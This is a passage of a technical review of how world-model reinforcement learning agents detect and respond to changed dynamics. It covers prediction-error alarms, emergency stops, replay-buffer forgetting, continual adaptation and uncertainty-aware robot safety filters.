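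The bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. The pixel detector's rate reached 4% in Boxing and 3% in the grid world. The ensemble detector's rate averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots, and reached 52% in the grid world. Frequent false alarms can make a detector appear fast. When the joints of a pole-balancing cart became much stiffer, the ensemble detector had an average delay of 1.7 steps, although its AUROC was only 0.52. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for an agent that halts at every alarm. If the rate is per step, the agent would stop about once every 100 steps in an unchanged environment.

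The bound also causes false alarms when the agent sees something it didn't see in training. In one grid, the agent trained only by walking from left to right, so it never saw the back of the door. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector often flagged the view back through the door instead of the goal, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised the accuracy to 0.91.

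### Stopping when predictions fail

Zollicoffer and colleagues do not specify how to respond to an alarm, but mention halting the agent so that a person can decide how to retrain it. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose an emergency stop as the fallback policy. At every step, their agent uses DreamerV3 to predict the next 16 observations. The agent stops if the average absolute difference between these predictions and the later sensor readings exceeds a threshold.

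The experiments show how the error behaves but do not test the stop itself. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged walker lost its balance after gravity rose by 50%, and the error increased with each fall. Stopping at that point would have been too late to prevent the first fall. The average also changes gradually, because an unexpected event at first affects only the last of the 16 predicted steps.

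In another experiment, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when its elbow's gear ratio tripled. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold high enough not to flag the pick-up would have missed the fault. Domberg and Schildbach found that some other changes were lost in the noise of the average error, though at least one individual measurement often changed clearly. They suggest monitoring such measurements separately.

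Those two agents received numerical measurements, but the method also works on images. In a lunar-lander simulation, an unexpected push moved the craft to the upper right while the predicted images showed it continuing to descend. The difference between the predicted and actual images showed where the error was. The researchers also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak in the prediction error even though the model was less accurate in real flight than in simulation.

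A large error does not mean that the agent is in danger, and Domberg and Schildbach warn against using it as a direct measure of safety. For a car, they suggest giving sideways errors more weight than errors along the road, which the driver can correct more easily. The right response also depends on the machine, since a robot arm can usually freeze but a quadcopter falls if it cuts its motors.

### Avoiding unfamiliar imagined states

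A planner can use a similar signal before the robot acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) adds a novelty detector to DINO-WM, a world model that encodes images with a pretrained network and predicts how the encoding changes. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It is trained on the same data as the world model, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the world model was also trained on few states like that one.

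The planner imagines many action sequences, keeps the best ones, samples new sequences around them and repeats. It gives each sequence the cost

L = distance from the goal + w · Σ reconstruction error of each imagined state

where w sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. Jing and Boularias tested it on simulated tasks in which a robot arm arranges grains, a rope or a cloth. The table shows the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal, so lower is better.

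| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Penalizing unfamiliar states nearly always helped, but the best penalty weight differed between tasks. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the cloth results fluctuate as the weight increases. The main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty discourages the planner from reaching unseen states, even useful ones.

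This check can prevent a bad action, whereas the emergency stop reacts to the result. Like any test of familiarity, however, the check cannot detect changed dynamics on a canal already familiar to the robot.

Checking whether imagined states are familiar may work less well in Dreamer. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer's model from unfamiliar states in four simulated robot tasks and let it imagine 50 steps. The imagined states drifted back towards familiar ones, so the model's measured uncertainty soon fell to its normal level. Meanwhile, the predicted body positions moved further from those the same actions produced in the simulator, and the model overestimated the rewards. A planner that rejects unfamiliar states would therefore accept most of such a sequence while its errors grew.

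### A monitor for a two-armed robot

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested a monitor on recordings of a real two-armed robot. A technician steered the robot remotely as it plugged in cables in a data centre, and the main failure was a dropped cable. The world model learns only from successful runs. Its inputs are camera images, which a pretrained network encodes, and recent joint positions and motor commands. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state, and the monitor uses either the average standard deviation or the prediction error as its score.

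Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using the scores of held-out normal runs. Ward and colleagues smooth the scores within each run and keep the highest one. The monitor flags a new run if its highest smoothed score exceeds the threshold, which 85% of normal runs should stay below. The table shows how often each type of score classified runs correctly, averaged over 32 splits of the normal runs.

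| Score | Normal runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| World model's standard deviation | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Probability under a model of normal data | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |

The test contained only seven normal runs and nine failures for each division. One failure changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points, so the best score's 3.8-point lead over the next-best existing method is smaller than the effect of a single run. The world model did reach that score with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters, and it runs fast enough for live use. In one recording, the model's standard deviation rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, which would have left some time to intervene. It also rose during harmless cable-grabbing attempts that the technician broke off.

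Seven calibration runs are too few for a strict guarantee. Even if the limit is the highest of seven normal scores, the next normal run has a one-in-eight chance of exceeding it. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 99 calibration runs. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues point out that worn hardware, sensor drift or a different operator can make them differ. *Foresight* (2026), a similar failure monitor for robots, has the same limitation.

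The monitor also worked on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. Ward and colleagues changed the block's colour to orange or green, halved its friction or removed it, and the scores were generally higher than normal in all four cases. The friction changes probably raised the scores because the model receives a short history, and a block that slides too far makes that history unusual. But the score alone does not show whether the colour or the friction has changed.

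### When appearance outweighs dynamics

Pixel error gives every pixel the same weight, however much it matters to the task. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, an object that covers four pixels makes up a tenth of a percent of the picture, so if it disappears, the average error rises by at most that much. Making the whole image 1% brighter raises the error about ten times as much, even if the dynamics haven't changed.

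Latent states do not remove the problem, because a model trained to reconstruct images has to encode whatever fills them. *StarWM* (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify an object's shape from DreamerV3's predicted latent state 15 steps ahead. The classifier was always right when the object stayed in one place, but its accuracy fell to 67.6% when the position varied at random. The latent state still recorded the position precisely, although it was irrelevant to the task.

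*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) compares the effect of changing the colours in Push-T with that of giving the world model the wrong action, with the two changes matched by how much they altered the pixels. In DINO-WM, the latent prediction error rose by 0.050 with the colour change and by 0.003 with the wrong action. In a second model with the same image encoder, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that the robot's actions no longer have their usual effect would therefore also react to a change of colour.

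A fixed threshold did even worse at recognising impossible events. Hristov and colleagues made videos of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a hole and either stops or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2, a large video model, had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. With a threshold chosen on separate scenes, the detector flagged about 69% of the physically possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. Its accuracy, with possible and impossible events weighted equally, was 53.9%, barely above chance.

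Some real changes even reduce the error. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a maze with a sealed room and then opened it. At recognising the new room, DreamerV3's surprise had an AUROC of 0.24 and its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.06. Both were far below chance, which means the scores were usually lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. The room's walls had the same textures as the other walls, which made the images easy to predict.

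Wen and colleagues trained the model to also estimate how much training experience supports each state-action pair, with a penalty that lowers the estimate wherever the data do not support it. The resulting uncertainty score detected the open room with an AUROC of 0.77, but it also flagged a room whose walls had only been repainted. In one demonstration, the agent turned back when the score stayed high for three frames, and it reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. The room it avoided was a repainted dead end with an unchanged layout, so this false alarm about the dynamics happened to save time. The same rule would have kept the agent from its goal if the goal had been in that room.

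Changing how a model learns can make its prediction error more specific to physical changes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a model's error when an object changes colour with its error when objects jump to random places. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports a similar test in a two-room simulation, where LeWorldModel's error was 1.3 times as high after a jump as after a colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for a model trained to compare the results of different actions from the same state. The advantage was smaller in Push-T, where the ratio was 2.5 for LeWorldModel and 3.4 for the other model.

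Ignoring every change in appearance would also be a mistake, because the policy often acts on the same images. Ward and colleagues recoloured the block in Push-T to make the policy fail. A robot that no longer recognises the block has reason to stop, even though the block moves as before. Another option is to correct the image. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) uses a vision-language model to find unfamiliar objects that distort the predictions, then paints them out before the robot plans.

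An agent can also treat surprise as a sign of faulty sensors instead of an outdated model. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a driving agent with several sensors drops the ones that cause high surprise and acts on the rest. This kept its performance high in simulation when glare or noise corrupted some of the sensors. But after a change in the dynamics, accurate sensors would also cause high surprise, and dropping them would leave the agent with only the observations that match its outdated model.

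For an agent with a single camera, the same paper has the model reconstruct each image without any history, so the test does not depend on the predicted dynamics. The agent ignores the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average. An image of the robot lying on familiar ice could pass this test, and the agent would then keep the image as evidence that its prediction was wrong.

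## A Dreamer agent that discards old experience after a change

An agent that keeps working after an alarm needs a model that fits the new conditions. It can train a new one, correct the old one, or reuse one from an earlier time when conditions were the same. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) combines a CUSUM test with a library of models that the agent can extend or reuse. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) adds a similar test to a Dreamer agent, which keeps its single model after an alarm but discards most of the data used to train it. Neither agent has a cautious fallback policy.

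### A library of models

MBCD (model-based context detection), an algorithm by Alegre and colleagues, keeps a separate dynamics model and policy for each set of dynamics it has encountered. Each model is an ensemble of five neural networks that together predict the next state and reward as a normal distribution. Disagreement between the networks widens this distribution, so a given prediction error counts for less where the agent has little data.

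For every other model k in the library, MBCD updates a sum after each step:

W_k ← max( 0, W_k + ln( p_k / p_current ) )

Here p_k and p_current are the probability densities that model k and the current model assigned to the actual outcome. The sum grows while model k predicts better than the current model. When the sum exceeds a threshold h, the agent switches to model k and its policy.

The agent uses another sum to detect dynamics that no model in the library fits. This sum compares the current model with a hypothetical one whose predictions are always wrong by δ standard deviations. Each measurement adds (z² − δ²)/2 to the sum, where z is the current model's error in standard deviations. When the sum exceeds h, the agent creates a new model.

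For the Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with 17 state measurements and a reward, Alegre and colleagues set δ to 2 and the threshold h to 100. If all 18 errors jump to 3 standard deviations, the sum grows by 45 per step and passes the threshold at the third step. If a change affects only one measurement and the other 17 errors stay at 1 standard deviation, each of those 17 subtracts 1.5 per step, so the affected error must exceed 7.4 standard deviations for the sum to grow.

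In theory, a threshold of 100 allows about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps. That figure holds only for exact models. MBCD learns its models from samples, so it starts testing only after a warm-up period. The length of this period depends on how much the networks still disagree. Alegre and colleagues argue that a warm-up is necessary because any method can fail if the dynamics may change arbitrarily fast.

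MBCD was tested on the Half-Cheetah with headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. It detected the faults and new targets within a few steps. When a new set of dynamics first appeared, the reward dropped for a while, because the agent had to train a new model and started with a copy of its previous policy. When familiar dynamics returned, it reloaded the matching model and performed almost optimally. After training, it nearly matched an agent with optimal policies and no detection delay, even when the dynamics changed every 25 steps. It never created a model for the wind, which changed the dynamics so little that a single policy worked with and without it.

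A library of models is therefore most useful when old conditions come back. If the conditions are new, such as a worn motor, the agent has to learn a model from scratch when it most needs one.

### Keeping the model and cutting the data

Dreamer stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps training its world model on batches from it. After a change, these batches still come mostly from the old dynamics. Yang's agent had about 150,000 transitions in its buffer, so even after 10,000 new ones, only 6% of the buffer would come from the new dynamics.

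When the alarm goes off, the agent limits the buffer to its 10,000 most recent transitions. It keeps the network that turns observations into latent states, since the change affects how the body moves and not how a given position looks to the sensors. It also keeps its policy and dynamics model, which it corrects through further training. The cut takes time to work because, at first, most of the 10,000 newest transitions predate the change, and they leave the buffer only as new ones arrive.

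The agent's alarm uses the Bayesian surprise that Dreamer already computes during training. The agent takes a reading every 100 simulator steps (frames) and expresses it in standard deviations from the average of 100 earlier readings, skipping the most recent few. CUSUM then adds up these deviations, with an allowance of 0.5, and triggers the alarm when the total passes 8. Yang also tried measuring surprise only on new transitions, but found that signal too weak and noisy.

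The experiments use a simulated two-legged walker, which the agent observes through numerical measurements instead of images. After 150,000 frames of training, the agent earned a return of about 900 per episode. Yang then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the walker's motors, and compared three agents. One continued training on the full buffer, one discarded old experience from the buffer, and one reset its dynamics model but kept its policy, to imitate MBCD's response to new dynamics. The table gives average returns over three seeds.

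| Change | Frames after the change | No response | Fresh dynamics model | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor gain halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Forgetting did best in the first 30,000 frames. Resetting the model caused a second collapse while the new model learned, but the reset agent later caught up, and Yang treats the two responses' later results as a tie. The agent that did nothing never recovered.

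The reasons for this ranking are less certain. Yang's descriptions leave it unclear whether the agent with the fresh model also discarded its old data. If it did not, its late recovery is surprising, because a new network trained mostly on old data should learn mostly the old dynamics. All three seeds started from the same trained agent, so they show little about how the result would vary between separately trained agents.

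These comparisons don't include any detection delay, because Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. In separate runs with doubled gravity, the online detector triggered the response. It fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three seeds, and the agent recovered to the same level as before. If a reading comes every 100 frames, an alarm after 200 frames means the first two readings averaged about 4.5 standard deviations above normal. The detector raised no false alarms before the change, but that period contained only about 1,000 readings over the three runs, too few to estimate its false alarm rate in long use. Yang reports no runs with the online detector for the weaker motors.

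### When old data are still worth keeping

Discarding old experience worsened performance after a smaller change. At 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that kept its whole buffer recovered to about 900, while the one that cut its buffer levelled off near 716. Much of the old experience was still useful, and 10,000 transitions were not enough to replace it.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the trade-off with a simple estimation problem. An agent has N observations, of which a fraction ρ come from the old dynamics. It can average all of them or only the latest w, of which a fraction ρ_w are old. Using only the latest gives a smaller expected squared error if the quantity has changed by more than

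M* = σ · √( (1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²) )

where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. Suppose the robot at the canal has a record of 900 crossings from before a thaw and 100 from after it, and σ is 0.46. Discarding the old crossings is then worthwhile if the success rate has changed by more than about 5 percentage points. With a smaller change, the old data are slightly wrong, but the noise in only 100 crossings does more harm.

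They tested this on the walker with five seeds. One agent trained on its full history, and another trained only on its latest 10,000 transitions. That limit was already in place before the change, so no alarm was needed to trigger it. A third agent kept a more varied sample of its past. The table gives average returns after the change.

| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
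| Motor gain halved | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Gain alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Judging by the bottom row, a false alarm would lose Yang's agent about 200 points per episode for as long as the limit stays in place. Real changes can cause problems too. When the gain alternates, discarding data would be a mistake even if a detector correctly reported every switch, because the old dynamics soon return. MBCD's library is better suited to this case.

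Whether discarding old data helped also depended on the size of the change. In a set of runs with separately trained agents, keeping only recent data lowered the score by 154 points when the motors fell to 60% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they fell to 50%. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, discarding old data raised the score by only 8 points after a motor failed, which is within the margin of error, and lowered it by 123 when the dynamics alternated.

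A permanent limit on the buffer may be a mistake, because once the old data are gone, it only discards useful new data. In the separate runs, an agent that emptied its buffer once, at the moment of the change, and then let it grow earned 425 with halved motors, compared with 288 for the agent limited to the latest 10,000 transitions and 220 for the one with the full history. But emptying the buffer once requires an alarm at the right time, and when the gain alternated, the agent that did so earned 312, compared with 487 for the one that kept everything.

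Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of whether to forget, using recordings of how strongly the joints responded to motor commands. In all five runs where the gain was permanently halved, their detector found the change one episode after it happened. The rule for forgetting also depends on the size of the change and a measure of how well age separates old data from current data. It was correct in only three of those five runs, and in 19 of 24 across all the recordings. The rule analysed complete recordings, so a robot could not yet use it while acting.

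Discarding by age can also remove accurate data when a change affects only one place. If a barge breaks the ice at one crossing, the robot's records of the streets are still correct. The usual replay buffer drops the oldest data first, so it can hold outdated data for a long time. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* proposes a variation that removes old transitions only near the states that have changed.

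### Why the detector misses slow drift

An agent's loss changes as it learns, even if the environment stays the same. A fixed baseline would therefore cause false alarms, so Yang's detector compares each reading with the recent past. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) draws the same distinction for data from online shops, between a reference window that moves with the data and a fixed one from before any drift. A moving baseline removes every slow trend, whether it comes from the agent's learning or from a joint wearing out.

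Suppose wear raises the loss by 0.2 standard deviations every 100 readings. The readings in the baseline are on average about 55 readings old, so each new reading is about 0.11 standard deviations above the baseline average. This is below the allowance of 0.5, so without noise the alarm never goes off. After 1,000 readings, or 100,000 frames, the loss has risen by two standard deviations. A detector with a fixed baseline would raise the alarm after about 340 readings.

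An abrupt change must also trigger the alarm before the moving baseline adapts to it. A lasting jump of 0.7 standard deviations exceeds the allowance and would trigger the alarm after 41 readings if the baseline were fixed. But the higher readings gradually raise the moving baseline, which shrinks the deviation before the sum reaches 8. By this arithmetic, only jumps of more than about 0.8 standard deviations trigger the alarm.

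A longer window would make slow changes easier to detect. The review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows catch sudden changes better but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. An agent could run tests with both window sizes, using a fixed baseline that it renews only after someone has checked the robot. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. The later study by Yang and colleagues included a walker on ground that became steadily more slippery. Keeping only recent data gained 94 points on average there, but the uncertainty was too large to show that it helped.

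### What happens while the agent relearns

An alarm 1,000 frames after the change comes within about one episode. The alarm changes only the data in the buffer. Yang's agent now has evidence that its model is wrong, but it keeps trying to walk at full speed and training its policy on imagined sequences from that model.

The walker's return over the first 30,000 frames after gravity doubled was 323, compared with about 900 before, and over the next 60,000 frames it was 459. An episode lasts 1,000 frames, so the total shortfall over these 90 episodes equals the reward from about 49 episodes before the change. Better data might not recover all of this, because the walker may be unable to reach 900 under twice the gravity. A fall in simulation only reduces the reward, but a real robot could break during the first few of these episodes. Yang does not report how often the walker fell.

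After the alarm, a fallback policy could make the robot stand still, crouch or walk slowly. This policy would also have to work under the new dynamics, and a crouch that is stable under normal gravity may not be under twice the load. Like the robot that always takes the bridge, a robot that only stood still would collect no data about walking under the new gravity.

The agent could not use the detector to decide when to resume walking. About 100 readings after the change, the baseline contains only post-change readings. If the model is still bad, its high loss now counts as normal, and the deviation returns to zero. An agent that treated zero deviation as a sign of safety would resume normal behaviour after about 10,000 frames, whether or not its model had improved. It would need a separate test, such as whether the loss has fallen back to its pre-change level.

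### Adapting all the time

Many researchers prefer models that correct themselves after every observation, which removes the need to decide whether a change has happened. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue against change detectors in general, based on programs that classify streams of data. They argue that a detector can only compare two samples, and that the result depends on where it divides them. Usually nobody can check whether an alarm was correct. When a program with a detector does better, it may be only because every alarm makes it retrain on recent data.

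One of their examples supports this suspicion. On a stream of electricity data, adding a detector raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but predicting that the last label would repeat gave 84.8%. They also found that classifiers retrained without a detector often did better than those with one. These classifiers only label data, though, and a wrong label doesn't put them at risk.

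*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to world models. Each time the agent replans, it takes one gradient step to reduce its prediction error on its five latest transitions. This nearly doubled its success at pushing blocks with unfamiliar shapes. The agent starts every episode from the original model, so it has to adapt again.

*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the corrections from one episode to the next. Over eight changes in simulated dynamics, the average best score rose from 0.267 to 0.678, and after 500 episodes the prediction error had fallen by 83%. However, the test avoids the problem that Yang's agent faces, because JEPA-TTT's agent starts with an empty buffer when the new dynamics begin, and they never change again. If they did, the buffer would be full of outdated transitions.

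A continually revised model can also retain outdated rules. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compared revising one model through a series of changes with rebuilding it after each change. Revising scored higher on average for all three language models tested. But in the last environment, where an old rule no longer existed, rebuilding scored higher for all three because the revised model still predicted that rule's effects.

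### Fast and slow corrections in ε-WM

*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of continuous adaptation. A model that reacts quickly to its errors also reacts to a brief knock, while one that reacts slowly stays wrong for longer after a real change. ε-WM makes corrections at two speeds.

It contains three neural networks, called experts, which do not change after training. At each step, every expert predicts the next state and compares its prediction with what happened. The errors then update three kinds of memory:

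- A fast state for each expert decays by 20% per step.
- A slow state for each expert accumulates errors and does not decay.
- A routing memory gives more weight to the experts that suit the current dynamics.

The fast state follows the rule F ← 0.8·F + 0.2·u, where u is a signal computed from the latest error. If a knock produces a signal of 1 for one step, F rises to 0.2 and falls to about 0.02 ten steps later. If a heavier load keeps the signal at 1, F reaches 0.49 after three steps and 0.89 after ten. The slow state moves further when its estimate is more uncertain and less when the errors are noisy. This is similar to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements.

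ε-WM reads the last 64 steps and then forecasts the next 40 without new observations. During the forecast, the fast correction fades, while the slow one and the weights of the experts stay fixed. Removing the fast correction raised the error one step ahead by 5% to 61%, depending on the dataset, and removing the slow one raised the error 40 steps ahead by 10% to 38%. The memories start empty for every forecast, so old observations cannot accumulate as they do in Dreamer's buffer. Nothing has to be retrained, because only these few numbers change.

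The researchers tested ε-WM against ten other models on five simulated datasets and one of real flights. In one simulated dataset, a different leg joint of the Half-Cheetah fails every 100 steps. In another, gravity, joint damping and body mass all change every 100 steps, each to between 0.3 and 3.4 times its normal value. The other three simulate two robot arms and a one-legged hopper. They include single changes, repeated switches, alternation between two settings, slow drift, brief pulses and impacts. The real data come from small aircraft whose engines or control surfaces failed in flight.

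In simulation, ε-WM's average error was 16.4% to 33.7% lower than the best competitor's on each dataset. For the arms and the hopper, it was 21.1% to 35.3% lower for every kind of sequence, including drift and switching. On the real flights it was 13.1% lower, but the statistical interval for that difference includes zero. After a change, ε-WM's error fell by 59% within four steps (0.2 seconds), compared with 49% for the strongest competitors.

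These margins are weak evidence about whether alarms are useful. The best competitors in simulation, ReBAL and MOLe, also adapt continuously. MBCD, which does use an alarm, did badly, and one of its five training runs failed completely on each robot arm. However, its library could hold at most four models in this test, while the payloads and friction levels took many values. Nobody has compared ε-WM with a Dreamer agent that discards old experience.

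The slow drift in these datasets is also faster than wear in a real machine. Each sequence lasts 15 seconds and drifts in small steps, such as a payload that grows from 1.4 to 1.7 kilograms. Over months of wear, a 64-step window would contain no visible change, but every window would contain a steady error, which the slow state could correct. ε-WM should therefore handle such gradual drift better than a detector with a moving baseline, provided its training data included equally worn joints.

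ε-WM learns how to interpret its errors from simulated changes of the same kinds used in the tests, which limits the method more generally. When Zhang and colleagues let gravity, damping and mass vary beyond the training range, its lead over ReBAL shrank to 5.9%, and the interval for that difference included zero. The method also works only with numerical measurements so far, and the researchers have not used it to control a real robot. On a simulated task with failing joints, a planner using ε-WM had the highest average return, 93.1 versus 79.3 for MOLe, but its lead over six of the ten competitors was not statistically clear.

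Even when the adaptation works, the planner acts on a wrong model for the first few steps. ε-WM combines its experts into a single forecast, so the planner has no range of outcomes from which to choose a worst case. The forecast errors would provide a warning. In one example, the one-step error jumped to 4.3 times its previous value as soon as a robot arm picked up an unexpected load. A supervisor could slow the arm whenever the error jumped and let it speed up again as the error fell. Zhang and colleagues use the error only to improve the forecast.

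## A robot safety filter built on an uncertain world model

The agents that adapt continually have no supervisor to take over while their models are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a supervisor for robots that use cameras. UNISafe overrides the task policy if the world model predicts an unavoidable failure, or if several neural networks differ too much in their predictions of what the next action will do. It is built on Dreamer's world model and was tested on a simulated car, a simulated robot arm and a real arm that played Jenga.

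### Imagined escapes from danger

A latent safety filter makes the quadrotor's reachability calculation on Dreamer's latent states instead of a grid of heights and speeds. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on recordings that people have labelled, is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The value V(z) is the lowest ℓ that the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible. Reinforcement learning estimates V from imagined sequences, using the update

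V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and γ is close to 1. The quadrotor's update also took a minimum over a set of possible forces. This one has no such minimum, so V is only as good as a single model's predictions.

Seo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training recordings never show the car inside it. When the model simulated driving in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such sequences learns to treat the route as safe.

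### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe adds an ensemble of five networks (ten for the car) beside the world model. Each network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. They learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. For K networks, the disagreement score is

u = −ln[ (1/K²) · Σ_i Σ_j D(i, j) ] + (1/K) · Σ_i ln D(i, i)

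This is a form of the Jensen-Rényi divergence. D(i, j) measures how much the predictions of networks i and j overlap. For a single number, with means μ and standard deviations σ,

D(i, j) = exp( −(μ_i − μ_j)² / 2(σ_i² + σ_j²) ) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)

For example, two networks might predict that a block will slide 10 and 11 centimetres. If both give a standard deviation of 0.25 centimetres, u is 0.67. If both give 1 centimetre, u is only 0.12, because the 1-centimetre difference is within the predicted randomness. The score therefore measures disagreement relative to aleatoric uncertainty, which a comparison of the means alone would ignore.

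The score u can never exceed ln K, which is 1.6 for five networks and 2.3 for ten. In a large latent space, even small disagreements between networks bring it close to this limit. Part of Dreamer's latent state here consists of 512 numbers. If two networks differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in each, u is within 1% of its maximum, so larger disagreements barely increase it.

### Calibrating the threshold

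As in the monitor for the two-armed robot, conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from held-out recordings. Consider nine such recordings of 20 steps each, with a tolerance of 10% of the steps. The method ignores the two highest values of u in each recording and takes the third highest as the recording's score. In order, the nine scores might be

0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.40

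If the designer accepts a 20% chance of error per recording, the threshold ε is the score at position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.26. A tenth recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has a 20% chance of scoring above 0.26. If it doesn't, at least 18 of its 20 steps stay at or below the threshold.

For Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 recordings and set both error rates to 10%, which makes the threshold ε the 28th smallest score. The 10% holds on average over the calibration sets they might have collected. The distribution they give for a fixed set implies about a 4% chance that more than 20% of ordinary recordings would exceed ε.

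The guarantee limits only false alarms. It places no limit on how many dangerous steps score below ε.

### A monitor and a fallback policy

UNISafe counts any step with a score above ε as a failure. It replaces ℓ(z) in the update for V with

min( ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or the networks disagree too much. Reinforcement learning then produces a new V and a policy that keeps the robot away from both. The robot avoids unfamiliar situations as well as states from which it could not avoid entering one.

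At each step, the filter checks the task policy's proposed action. If u is at most ε and V of the predicted next state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts the robot and calls for a person if u exceeds ε even for the fallback action.

### What the filter prevented

The simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only go straight or steer left or right. Its true safe set is known from a grid calculation, so the researchers could check V at every state. They first trained on 1,000 recordings without any failures. UNISafe classed 5% of the unsafe states as safe. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it classed 56% of them as safe, so its accuracy depends heavily on calibration. A detector that considered only how common a predicted latent state was, and not the action, missed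 44% of the unsafe states. This is consistent with the imagined jump, in which the model predicts a familiar state after an unfamiliar action.

They then placed a round obstacle in the middle and added 50 random recordings, a few with collisions. LatentSafe, an earlier filter by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy that doesn't use uncertainty, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% with LatentSafe. Across all starting positions, about 10,000 in total, it kept the car safe 97% of the time with UNISafe and 98% with LatentSafe. With 500 or more random recordings, the two filters classified states equally well, so the uncertainty score helps mainly when the data have gaps.

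In the second task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model was trained on 3,000 recordings, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
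| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, comparing only means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved failures but overrode more than a third of the steps. The version that compared only the networks' means failed slightly less often but left many more attempts unfinished. How often caution leaves attempts unfinished also depends on the task policy. With a policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished attempts from 4% to 28%.

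For Jenga, the world model learned from 720 recordings with two cameras, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a more cautious margin. The tower always had the same arrangement, apart from small shifts in the blocks.

### When the networks agree on an outdated rule

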